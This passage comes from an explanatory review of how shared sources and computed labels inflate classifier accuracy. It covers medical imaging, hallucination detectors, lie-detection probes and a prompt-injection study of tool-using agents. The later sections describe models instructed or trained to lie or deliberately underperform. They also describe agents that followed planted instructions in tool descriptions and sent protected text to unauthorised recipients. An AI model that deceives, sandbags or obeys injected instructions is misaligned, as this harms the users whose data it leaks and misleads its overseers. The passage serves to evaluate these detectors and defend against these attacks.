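In dentistry, readers often cannot tell how researchers divided the data. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications on networks that assess bone loss around the teeth. Only four confirmed that no patient appeared in both training and test data. The other 12 divided the data by image or did not say how they divided it. A full set of dental X-rays contains 14 to 20 images of the same mouth, so dividing by image can put the same patient in both sets.

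Accuracy at detecting bone loss ranged from 73% to 97% in the dental studies. Nobody can estimate how much of this accuracy depends on shared patients without knowing how the researchers split their data. Hashim and colleagues considered patient overlap between the training and test sets enough by itself to rate a study at high risk of bias.

### When a shared slide adds only a little

Sharing sources between training and test sets doesn't always inflate accuracy as much as it did with brain scans. The standard dataset for detecting malaria, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contains 27,558 images of single blood cells, half of them infected. The cells come from about 200 microscope slides, and researchers almost always split them into training and test sets at random. Cells from one slide share the same staining, lighting, focus and background.

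In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of shared patients by keeping each patient's cells on one side of the train-test split. Their small network was 97.06% accurate when cells were divided at random and 95.61% accurate when slides were kept apart. Its error rate therefore rose by about half, from 2.94% to 4.39%.

The difference of 1.45 points is close to the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.02 points with slides kept apart. But all eight networks that Hou and colleagues tested scored lower when slides were kept apart, by 0.25 to 1.45 points, and they treat this agreement as their main evidence for inflation. They do not calculate a significance level from it because the networks all used the same cells and slides, so the results are not independent.

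The effect is probably small partly because a slide doesn't determine the label. Most red blood cells in an infected person are healthy, so a single slide can supply both infected and healthy cells, whereas every slice of a patient's brain has the same diagnosis. The task is also easier because a stained parasite is usually visible in the cell. A network that already scores about 96% on new slides can gain at most about four points when training and test cells come from the same slides.

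Even this small effect changed which design looked best. When cells were divided at random, the small network beat MobileNetV2, which has about 100 times as many parameters, by 97.06% to 96.90%. When slides were kept separate, MobileNetV2 led by 96.51% to 95.61%. Four design choices that had each seemed to add 0.37 to 0.78 points now changed the result by −0.08 to +0.24 points, well within the variation between runs.

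When Hou and colleagues trained the original network and a modified version on randomly divided cells, the modified version scored 7.0 points higher on a separate dataset, so it seemed much better at handling images from elsewhere. When they repeated the training with each slide's cells kept on the same side of the split, the lead shrank to 1.8 points, with a variation of about 5.5 between runs. An earlier version of their work had presented the 7.0-point lead as a contribution.

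### When patients are separate but the hospital is shared

All the cells in the NIH malaria dataset come from one hospital, in Chittagong, Bangladesh, so Hou and colleagues also tested their network on cells from a European laboratory, infected with the same species of parasite. The change of laboratory lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 79.5%. This drop of about 16 points was roughly eleven times as large as the drop from keeping slides apart within the original dataset.

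Chest X-rays provide the best-known evidence that a network can use the hospital itself as a shortcut. The network that Zech and colleagues trained at Mount Sinai and the NIH, described earlier, had an AUC of 0.931 there and 0.815 in Indiana. No patient from either training institution was in both the training and test sets, so shared patients cannot explain the difference. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), the journal version of the study, describes how they traced the difference to the hospital.

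The researchers trained a separate network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. They then divided a sample of NIH images into 49 regions and checked which ones identified the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 were each enough to identify an image as coming from the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The strongest clues included the metal markers technicians place in the picture to show left and right. But since most other regions also identified the hospital, covering the markers would not have solved the problem.

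Even within a single hospital, X-rays can reveal which department took them. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Only afterwards, by looking at the images, did the researchers discover that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

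The department would have been a weak shortcut for these X-rays. Over 90% of them came from the wards, so a predictor that ranked every ward patient above every emergency patient would have an AUC of only about 0.51. The department could be a much more useful shortcut at a hospital that used one scanner mainly for intensive care and another for outpatients.

A network's ability to name the hospital does not prove that a pneumonia detector uses this information. Stronger evidence comes from the experiment described earlier, in which making pneumonia much more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH raised the AUC at the training hospitals but lowered it in Indiana. The reverse imbalance, with pneumonia rates of 9.9% at the NIH and 0.1% at Mount Sinai, had the same effect. Compared with equal rates, the AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.849 at the training hospitals and fell from 0.732 to 0.683 in Indiana.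 So the network could use the difference in rates whichever hospital had more pneumonia.

Early COVID-19 research had a more extreme version of this problem. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray* (2021) points out that most published models used comparison images from a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou, China. The COVID-19 images were generally of adults. If every comparison image shows a child and every COVID-19 image shows an adult, a network can score 100% by recognising children's chests.

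In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) used techniques that show which parts of an image influence a network. They found that COVID-19 detectors relied on features unrelated to the disease and did worse at new hospitals. The National Academies list the paper among their references on shortcut learning, along with similar work on skin cancer and hip fractures.

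Medical images can also reveal things nobody would expect to find in them. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. They had over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Dartmouth Health, which led the study, describes the results as highly accurate, whereas *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate.

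Even moderate accuracy needs an explanation, since eating beans leaves no known mark on the knee. The networks may have picked up other information related to diet. Hill, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, said that the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender, and that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Diet varies with age, sex and region, and X-rays vary with the equipment at each clinic, so a real association between knee X-rays and eating beans is quite possible. Unlike an association with the random labels for the brain scans, this one could hold for new patients from the same clinics, so keeping training and test patients separate would not remove it.

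### Why accuracy can fall at another hospital without a shortcut

A lower score at a new hospital does not prove that a network relied on a shortcut. The new hospital may have fewer ill patients, harder cases or different labels, any of which can lower the score even of a network that used only the lungs. Zech and colleagues acknowledge this and add that accuracy could also rise there, for example if a network was trained on carelessly labelled images and then tested only on clear cases chosen by a physician.

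The hospitals in the study differed in all these ways. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use when patients are too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling method also counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Each of these differences requires its own control.

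A classifier's precision, the share of its positive results that are correct, depends on how common the disease is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At its home hospital, the malaria network of Hou and colleagues has a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 97.4%. Its precision would be 80% if 10% of cases were positive, but 27% if only 1% were. With the European laboratory's figures, a sensitivity of 74.0% and a specificity of 82.7%, precision would be 32% if 10% of cases were positive.

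The falls to 27% and 32% have different causes. Reporting each hospital's sensitivity and specificity, or its AUC, shows which cause is responsible. These measures don't account for differences in difficulty, so they can still change if the rarer cases at one hospital are also milder.

**Difficulty.** To find out whether a new hospital's cases are simply harder, one can train a second network there and use it as a local benchmark. Zech and colleagues trained networks at Mount Sinai and the NIH separately and tested each at both, which makes this comparison possible:

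| AUC of the network | On Mount Sinai images | On NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 |
| Trained at the NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 |

The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.085 when it was tested on NIH images. But the network trained on NIH images reached only 0.750 on them, just 0.033 higher than the Mount Sinai network. That difference may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. Most of the fall probably occurred because the NIH images or labels were harder for any network to predict.

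The NIH network's AUC fell by 0.055, from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. That drop understates the problem, because the network trained at Mount Sinai reached 0.802 there, which is 0.107 higher than the NIH network. Some of this gap may come from unequal training data, since Mount Sinai had more than ten times as many positive images. The Mount Sinai network may also have learned shortcuts and labelling habits that help it only at that hospital.

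When a classifier's accuracy falls at a second hospital, it can be unclear whether the cause is a difference in the images or in how they were labelled. To separate the two, the same experts could relabel a sample from both hospitals without knowing where each image came from. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* (2023) compares results on the public collection from Guangzhou with results on X-rays from a hospital in Hainan. The average F1 of one network, VGG, was 0.19 lower on the Hainan images, and the paper concludes that good performance on public datasets is spurious.

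But the Hainan hospital based its diagnoses on pathogen tests and clinical findings as well as X-rays, so the labels may have changed along with the images. The network's F1 fell by 0.32 for viral pneumonia and 0.24 for bacterial pneumonia, which together with the average implies a fall of only about 0.02 for healthy children. One would expect this pattern if the two hospitals determined the cause of pneumonia differently. It could also arise if the network had learned a shortcut for telling viral from bacterial pneumonia in Guangzhou.

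The malaria comparison has a similar ambiguity. The original dataset came with the individual cells already cut out, but Hou and colleagues had to cut out the healthy cells in the European images themselves. If they had done this badly, most of the network's additional errors should have been on healthy cells. But its accuracy fell by about 20 points on infected cells (sensitivity) and about 15 on healthy cells (specificity). They conclude that poor cutting was probably not the main cause of the drop, though it may have contributed.

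The best control for a suspected shortcut is to change how strongly it predicts the label in training while keeping the outside test the same. Zech and colleagues did this by varying the pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals. They tested every network on the same Indiana patients with the same labels, so differences in the test data can't explain why some networks did worse than others. The network trained with equal rates had a higher AUC on these patients than any of the four trained with unequal rates.

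The Indiana figures are imprecise, and the four lower results are not independent because they come from the same images. But the design answers the objection about different patients and labels, which a simple comparison between two hospitals cannot do.

### Shortcuts that survive an external test

Good accuracy at a new hospital could also come from shortcuts. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* (2026) describes a system that was trained on the Guangzhou X-rays and reached 93% accuracy on a second public dataset. The two datasets share no images, but ruling out shortcuts would also require knowing where the second dataset's pneumonia and healthy images came from. If they came from different places, a network might again be able to tell them apart by their source.

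Testing on a new hospital, like testing on a prompt dataset left out of training, exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Some medical shortcuts work almost everywhere because hospitals treat patients in similar ways. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. The tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse, so a network may learn to look for the tube instead. It would then do well at any hospital whose X-rays include treated patients, but miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

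Breaking results down by patient and image type can help find such cases. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) tested their previously trained network on a newer set of 5,893 patients, taking account of clinical factors, patient demographics and how staff had acquired the images. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for detecting shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each image.

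For a collapsed lung, it would be most useful to report accuracy separately for X-rays taken before and after doctors inserted a chest tube. Doctors still need the diagnosis when they read the earlier X-rays, as they do in the hours before anyone orders antibiotics in the sepsis study.

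## Which AI safety evaluations compute their labels from something the classifier can see?

Researchers who build detectors for false statements, lies or attacks involving AI systems need thousands of labelled examples, and having experts label them is slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore compute the labels, and in several evaluations they do so using something the detector can at least partly see.

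| What the label should record | What determines it | Where that becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is false | Its word overlap with a reference answer | Overlap falls as the answer gets longer, and a detector can see the length |
| The answer is false | Which of two prepared texts it is | The texts may differ in style |
| The model is lying | Whether its instructions told it to lie | The model's internal activations depend on its instructions |
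| An AI agent carried out an attack | In part, whether the experimenters planted malicious text | The planted text is the condition under comparison |

### A cut-off on word overlap

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Hallucination detectors are meant to recognise these from the answer itself, or from the model's internal states and the probabilities it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). To evaluate a detector, researchers need to know which answers were false. Question-answering datasets include a reference answer to each question, so a program can compute the label by comparing the model's answer with the reference.

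The usual comparison is ROUGE, a family of scores designed for computer-written summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

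Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if this score is below a cut-off such as 0.3.

If the reference is "Canberra", the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shares one word with it and scores 2 / (6 + 1) = 0.29, so the rule labels it a hallucination. If the reference is "in the summer of 1969", the false answer "in the summer of 1959" shares four words with it and scores 8 / 10 = 0.8, so the rule labels it correct.

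Length affects the score because it is in the denominator. Even an answer that contains every word of the reference scores below 0.3 if it is more than 5.67 times as long. With a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more scores below 0.3. A detector has no access to the reference, so it can't recover the whole rule, but it can recover this part from the answer's length. This is partial circularity, as in the patent search experiment.

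In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much the labelling rule matters by scoring six detectors against two sets of labels for the same answers. The answers came from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which were given about 11,600 questions from three datasets. The first set of labels used ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. For the second, the language model GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal.

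The table shows four of these detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. Perplexity reflects how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations of sampled answers differ, and eRank estimates how many independent directions the representations span.

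| Detector | AUC against ROUGE labels | AUC against the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, which is the difference of 0.268 divided by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score gives a fall of 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing. Semantic entropy scored the lowest of the four against ROUGE labels but the highest against the judge's labels.

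Each of these detectors' scores fell most on this combination of model and dataset. For Llama, averaged over the three datasets, eRank's score fell from 0.765 to 0.638 and Eigenscore's from 0.763 to 0.686, but those of perplexity and semantic entropy each rose by about 0.01. The Llama results therefore don't fully support Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that performance drops steeply across all methods.

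Answer length explains part of this pattern. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral. But perplexity's correlation with length was 0.84 for Llama, and its score for that model hardly changed, so correlation with length alone does not predict how far a detector's score will fall.

In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new claims. On NQ-Open, an AUC against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. Giving the models five example answers had the opposite effect for Llama, which then wrote answers closer in form to the references. The gap between eRank's two scores shrank from 0.127 to 0.029.

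Three people rated each of 200 Mistral answers to find out which labels were better. Of the answers that ROUGE labelled hallucinations, the raters considered only 40% wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge labelled hallucinations. Each method caught 96% of the answers that the raters considered wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures probably overstate how often either method errs on ordinary answers.

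### When the detector and the label share a bias

Label errors do not always favour one detector over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that are unrelated to a detector's scores from errors that depend on something that also affects the scores.

Let A be a detector's AUC against the truth. Suppose that a share α of the answers labelled correct are really correct, and so are a share β of the answers labelled wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores among true answers and among false ones, the measured AUC is

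0.5 + (α − β)(A − 0.5).

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71, and a true AUC of 0.70 as 0.64. Every detector's AUC moves closer to 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. If the label and the detector both depend on length, this formula no longer applies, and the measured AUC can be higher than the true one.

Some detectors depend on answer length by construction. Negative sequence probability multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token of its answer and treats a small product as a sign of uncertainty. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty. The longer answer is scored as much less certain, even though every token has the same probability in both answers.

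Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four models and four datasets, using seven ways of computing the labels. Negative sequence probability had an absolute rank correlation of 0.9 with answer length. Labels from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 had a correlation of −0.6 with length, so longer answers were more often labelled wrong. The judge's labels had zero correlation with length.

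Two trained detectors provide the clearest evidence that a classifier can learn this bias. The scores of the detector trained on ROUGE-L labels had an absolute rank correlation of 0.7 with length. The correlation was zero for the detector trained on a language-model judge's labels.

The researchers also had four people rate each of 450 answers. The kappa coefficient was 0.83 to 0.86 between any two people and 0.80 to 0.85 between a person and the judge. For ROUGE-L, it was about 0.46 at a cut-off of 0.1, 0.20 at 0.3, and zero at 0.5, which several earlier studies had used. Using only ROUGE-L's recall, which leaves the answer's length out of the calculation, raised kappa to between 0.71 and 0.75. But a model could score well on recall by listing several candidate answers, one of which is right.

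### Length as a real sign of error

Length remains useful to a detector even with better labels. Janiak and colleagues used it as a surface-only baseline, a simple predictor that shows how much of a score can be achieved with surface features alone. Against the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers reached a mean AUC of 0.713 for Mistral, higher than Eigenscore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635) and close to semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the best length measure was the variation in length among ten answers (0.751), and the best detector was perplexity (0.784).

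These results seem to conflict with those of Santilli and colleagues, whose length baselines ranked last when a language model judged the answers. But they used the length of a single answer, which was also the weakest predictor for Llama in Janiak's comparison (0.671). Variation in length among ten answers partly measures whether the answers agree, so it doesn't succeed purely because of verbosity. The difference between using one answer and ten doesn't fully explain the conflict, because for Mistral even the length of a single answer (0.693) beat perplexity.

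A further experiment by Janiak and colleagues suggests that length stops distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers are long. They asked the same questions with prompts that called for shorter or longer answers. With the concise prompt, correct answers averaged 29.5 in length and incorrect ones 65.7. With the prompt for long answers, the averages were 196.9 and 197.1, and the quartiles were also almost identical. Answer accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%, which the researchers take as evidence that longer answers give a model more room for error. A detector that relies on length could therefore do well in an evaluation with short answers and fail in a product that writes paragraphs.

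### Does a language-model judge bring the circularity back?

The replacement labels may be more independent of the detector's input than ROUGE's, even though they come from a language model that reads the same answer as the detector. Unlike the detector, this judge compares the answer with the reference. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally short and fluent, and a detector can't predict from either word alone which one the judge will accept.

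A language-model judge could still share a bias with a detector that asks a language model to state its confidence in words. Santilli and colleagues suggest vocabulary and writing style as possible sources of this bias. If both systems rated answers with an assured tone as more likely to be true, the judge would mark some false answers correct because of their tone, and the detector would make the same error. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against human ratings before using it on a new task or dataset.

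Human ratings cannot reveal a mistake that the human raters and the judge both make. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, both label refusals as hallucinations. A detector that recognised phrases such as "I don't know" would therefore be credited with catching false statements, although the model had asserted nothing. The evidence for judges also comes mainly from short factual questions with one right answer, so it gives weaker support for using them on long reports, which may have no reference answer.

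### Prepared answers

Some hallucination datasets pair a correct answer to each question with a deliberately false one written by a language model. They label each answer by its origin, without anyone judging it individually. These labels can all be right, but if the false answers have a recognisable style, a detector can match the labels without recognising falsehood. Many malicious-prompt datasets have the same problem because they label each prompt by its source.

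*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 methods for detecting hallucinations on six datasets. It reports that the prompts in four of the datasets contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer. The wording of these answers affects the model's internal activations, so a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those activations, may detect the wording rather than any uncertainty in the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call this the teacher-forcing artifact, because "teacher forcing" means feeding a model prepared text instead of letting it write its own.

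A test of the effect of wording used a program that has no access to the model's internals. The program compares texts by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions.

This baseline may have had an unfair advantage. The paper's formula compares the false answer with the reference answer, so it gives one number for the pair and cannot rank the two. If the program instead compared each candidate with the reference, it had access to the correct answer, and an AUC of 0.98 would not show that false answers are recognisable by style alone. A fairer baseline would receive only the text of one answer at a time.

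Comparing the same probe's results on prepared answers and on the model's own answers is more convincing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed DRIFT, a probe that reads how activations change between the model's layers. On HaluEval, it reached an AUC of 0.96 with prepared answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Their main claim is that teacher forcing, which feeds the model prepared answers, inflates AUC by up to 0.43, but they do not show how they calculated that figure. It equals, for example, the difference between one method's AUC of 1.00 on HaluEval and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but these are different datasets. The 0.34 drop in DRIFT's AUC is safer to rely on, although other tables in the paper give different AUCs for DRIFT on HaluEval, 0.91 and 0.64.

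The inflation also affected only some of the methods, because a shortcut in a benchmark raises a method's score only if the method can use it. On HaluEval, six of the 22 methods had an AUC above 0.85, while the other 16 were below 0.70, many of them near chance.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that two probes survive their controls, DRIFT and the simpler SAPLMA from 2023. Both require training on labelled examples. On HaluBench, which they describe as freely written answers labelled by an automated judge, each probe reached an AUC of 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. On TruthfulQA, the probes reached 0.73 and 0.75, only slightly above the text-only baseline's 0.69.

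Neither probe did better than chance on RAGTruth, which contains expert-labelled answers that models gave using supplied documents. DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46. According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, but its main results table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how activations vary across ten answers. That method may deserve more attention than it gets in the text.

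Even the good results on HaluBench call for some caution. The text-only baseline's AUC on that dataset is 0.77 in the results table but about 0.50 in a figure in the same paper. If 0.77 is right, wording could account for much of the probes' 0.91. DRIFT, trained on HaluBench, had an AUC of 0.52 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested it on RAGTruth.

### Instructions to lie

Deception is harder to label than error, because nobody can directly observe whether a language model intends to deceive. Researchers often address this by instructing the model to lie, then labeling its response as deceptive.

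*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the procedure, which builds on earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Researchers insert one factual statement as the model's reply in two conversations, one beginning with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be dishonest. They train a probe on the activations at each token of the reply to predict which instruction the conversation began with. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot use whether the completed statement is true.

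The label therefore records the instruction. Activations at each token reflect all the text that came before, including the instruction, so a probe can match the labels perfectly by detecting whether the conversation began with a request to lie, even if the model doesn't go on to lie.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the two coincide. Let d_honest be the share of cases in which the model lies after the honest instruction and d_deceptive the share in which it lies after the deceptive one. With equally many of each, the label "instructed to deceive" matches "the model lied" at a rate of

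½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

If the construct is lying, and a model lies in 2% of cases after the first instruction and 70% after the second, the label validity is ½ (0.98 + 0.70) = 84%.

In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no information about the question, so the model told no lie under either instruction. Probes could still distinguish the instructions. In another test, every conversation contained an instruction to deceive, but the model did not always comply. The two usable comparisons gave AUCs of 0.607 and 0.080 for separating compliance from non-compliance, so the probes did not consistently track whether the model lied. Both experiments used a simple game with short answers, and the results may not carry over to longer deception.

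However, probes trained on such instructions have reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on examples of strategic deception outside their training data, according to results by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Jayabahu cites. A probe that only recognised the wording of one instruction would not score this well. But the test scenarios may also contain cues that encourage lying, and a probe could respond to those.

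Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to settle this. The three work at Google DeepMind and are interested in strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify several reasons why the label "deceptive" may be wrong even when the model's statement is false:

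- The behaviour may be a trained reflex. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, but it probably has no aim concerning what Alice believes.
- The model may be playing a role. Many evaluations, including that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, place the model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, and the model may treat this as a request to act a part.
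- The prompt may have changed what the model believes. In that case, a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere could be honest.

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by detecting lies instead, meaning statements the model believes to be false. They then don't have to judge the model's purpose, but they still have to establish what it believes. Smith and colleagues consider this and other workarounds useful but not sufficient on their own.

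The choice of training data can also leave it unclear what a probe measures. In Jayabahu's main experiment, a prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and tells it to report that value truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the instructed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be learning either. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the true value and its AUC for the instructed answer must add up to 1.

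Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it answered every rival in the test falsely. A probe trained only on ally conversations then had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value with an AUC of 1.000, so the first probe's low AUC does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

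Ordinary held-out testing would not have exposed the ambiguity. For Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on new ally conversations, but their AUCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986. The network that had to tell stars from moons posed the same problem. Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which the developers of a monitor may not have. The combined training set was also about twice as large. In addition, the prompt stated the secret value, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it.

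Other training sets do not tie the label to the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. One of them, by Cundy and Gleave, was trained on pairs of truthful and dishonest replies to the same instructions and user message. The probe therefore cannot predict the label from the instructions, though it might from differences in wording between the replies.

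Probes can also transfer to other kinds of lies. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on what the paper calls contextual falsehoods also detected introspective ones. On politically motivated falsehoods, they had an AUC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. Across eight models that researchers had deliberately given a fault, one probe had a median AUC of 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 for a score based on the model's own report. For a model trained to underperform in mathematics, the probes' AUC was only 0.63. The good results are hard to attribute to one form of instruction, but they do not show that the probes would detect every kind of deception.

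### An experimental condition in the grading rule

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read files or send messages. It relies on a written description of what each tool does, so an attacker who controls the description can plant instructions in it. Security researchers test agents by planting such instructions and recording whether the agent follows them. They need a grading rule to label the record of each run as, for example, "benign" or "attack".

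In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited one of their own experiments, in which this rule had gone wrong. They had given four small open models simple tasks with local tools and invented data. In the clean condition, the tool descriptions were ordinary. In the two poisoned conditions, an instruction to forward what the agent retrieved appeared in either a tool's description or a summary of the available tools. Attacks appeared to succeed only in the poisoned conditions.

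The grader began by computing a flag, A. It set A to 1 if the run was not a check of ordinary usefulness and its condition was not clean, and to 0 otherwise. After some preliminary checks, it assigned labels as follows:

| Flag | What the agent did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | Anything | Benign |
| A = 1 | Sent protected text to an outbox | Critical exploit |
| A = 1 | Used at least two capabilities | Attack success |
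| A = 1 | Anything else | Hijack attempt |

The grader could not label a clean run an attack, even if the agent sent out protected text, and it could not label a poisoned run benign once the run had passed the preliminary checks. If an agent ignored the planted text and used two tools exactly as the user had authorised, the grader still recorded a successful attack. Part of the difference between conditions therefore came from the labelling rule and would have appeared however the agents behaved.

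Software tests had not caught the fault. One of them treated the flag plus two capabilities as a correct example of an attack, the same mistaken assumption as in the grader. Repetition did not help either, because all the models ran with randomness switched off, so the same request always produced the same output and the same wrong label.

This repetition also made the experiment look much larger than it was. Ahmed and Abbas found that its 10,200 recorded runs contained only 180 different requests (15 tasks in three conditions for four models), each repeated between 11 and 162 times. Treating all the runs as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about √(10,200/180), or 7.5. Splitting the runs at random into training and test sets would almost certainly put copies of training examples in the test set, an extreme version of the shared-source split.

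Ahmed and Abbas then wrote a new grader that used only what the agent had done and what the user had authorised. Of 70 requests that the old grader had labelled attack successes or hijack attempts, 58 were authorised, benign work. Ten had outputs that the experiment's software could not interpret, one was an ordinary failure, and one was still a hijack attempt. Three of the four critical exploits were genuine, since the agent had read a protected note and sent its text to an unauthorised destination.

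The corrected results still contain some evidence of an attack. All three transfers occurred in poisoned conditions, and the matching clean runs did only what the user had authorised. But all three involved the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and only two of its tasks. Among the tasks with at least two capabilities, each of the three conditions had 56 requests. If three transfers were spread at random over these 168 requests, there would be about a 29% chance that none fell in the clean condition. Ahmed and Abbas rightly present the transfers as individual cases, not as an estimate of how often the attack works.

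The new grader could not interpret 84 of the 180 requests, including all 45 from Mistral 7B. Nobody knows what the agents would have done if the software had interpreted their output, so these 84 requests are not evidence that the agents resisted attack.

### The treatment-invariance test

The audit includes a simple test for this kind of fault. Write B for the record of what the agent did, T for the experimental condition, and f for the grading rule. For any two conditions T₀ and T₁, the rule should satisfy

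f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁).

The tester keeps the record of behaviour fixed, changes only the name of the condition, and grades the run again. If the label changes, the grading rule uses the condition directly. The old grader failed this test, because switching off the flag changed 31 "attack success" labels although the behaviour was the same.

The same idea applies to other computed labels if we first decide what should not affect them. Repeating a correct answer should not make it false, so Janiak's repetition experiment is much like an invariance test for ROUGE that varies length instead of the condition.

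A deception label can correctly change even when the reply doesn't, because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on what the speaker believes and wants. In the instruction pairs, the reply stays the same and the label changes. This would be an error if the label were meant to record whether the reply is true, but a label for intent could change because the instruction may change the model's intention. Researchers would have to show that it did.

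A grading rule can pass the test and still be invalid. A grader that labelled every run benign would pass, because changing the condition would never change its output. Ahmed and Abbas had two reviewers grade the 96 interpretable requests without knowing the condition or the model. The reviewers agreed with each other every time but differed from the new grader on four requests. In one, an agent had sent weather information to an unauthorised recipient. The reviewers judged this a successful attack, but the grader labelled it a hijack attempt because the agent had not completed the objective the rule required. The disagreement is about what counts as success, and hiding the condition from the grader cannot settle that.

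The test can also miss a condition that affects the record before the label is computed. Suppose a program marks a tool call as "suspicious" whenever the tool description is poisoned, and saves that mark in the record of the agent's behaviour. The tester would change the name of the condition but keep the mark fixed, so the label would stay the same. Ahmed and Abbas deliberately built such a case, and their checking software failed to detect it. To find this fault, an auditor has to trace how the software produced each field in the record.

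## Do malicious-prompt classifiers keep their accuracy on datasets they have not seen?

Most malicious-prompt classifiers lose some accuracy on datasets they have not seen, and a few lose nearly all of it. These classifiers often score close to 100% on new prompts from their training datasets, but those scores are weak evidence of accuracy on other datasets. Showing that accuracy falls is easier than explaining why. The classifier may have relied on a shortcut, or the new dataset may contain a different kind of attack or define "malicious" differently.

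### How researchers assemble the benchmarks

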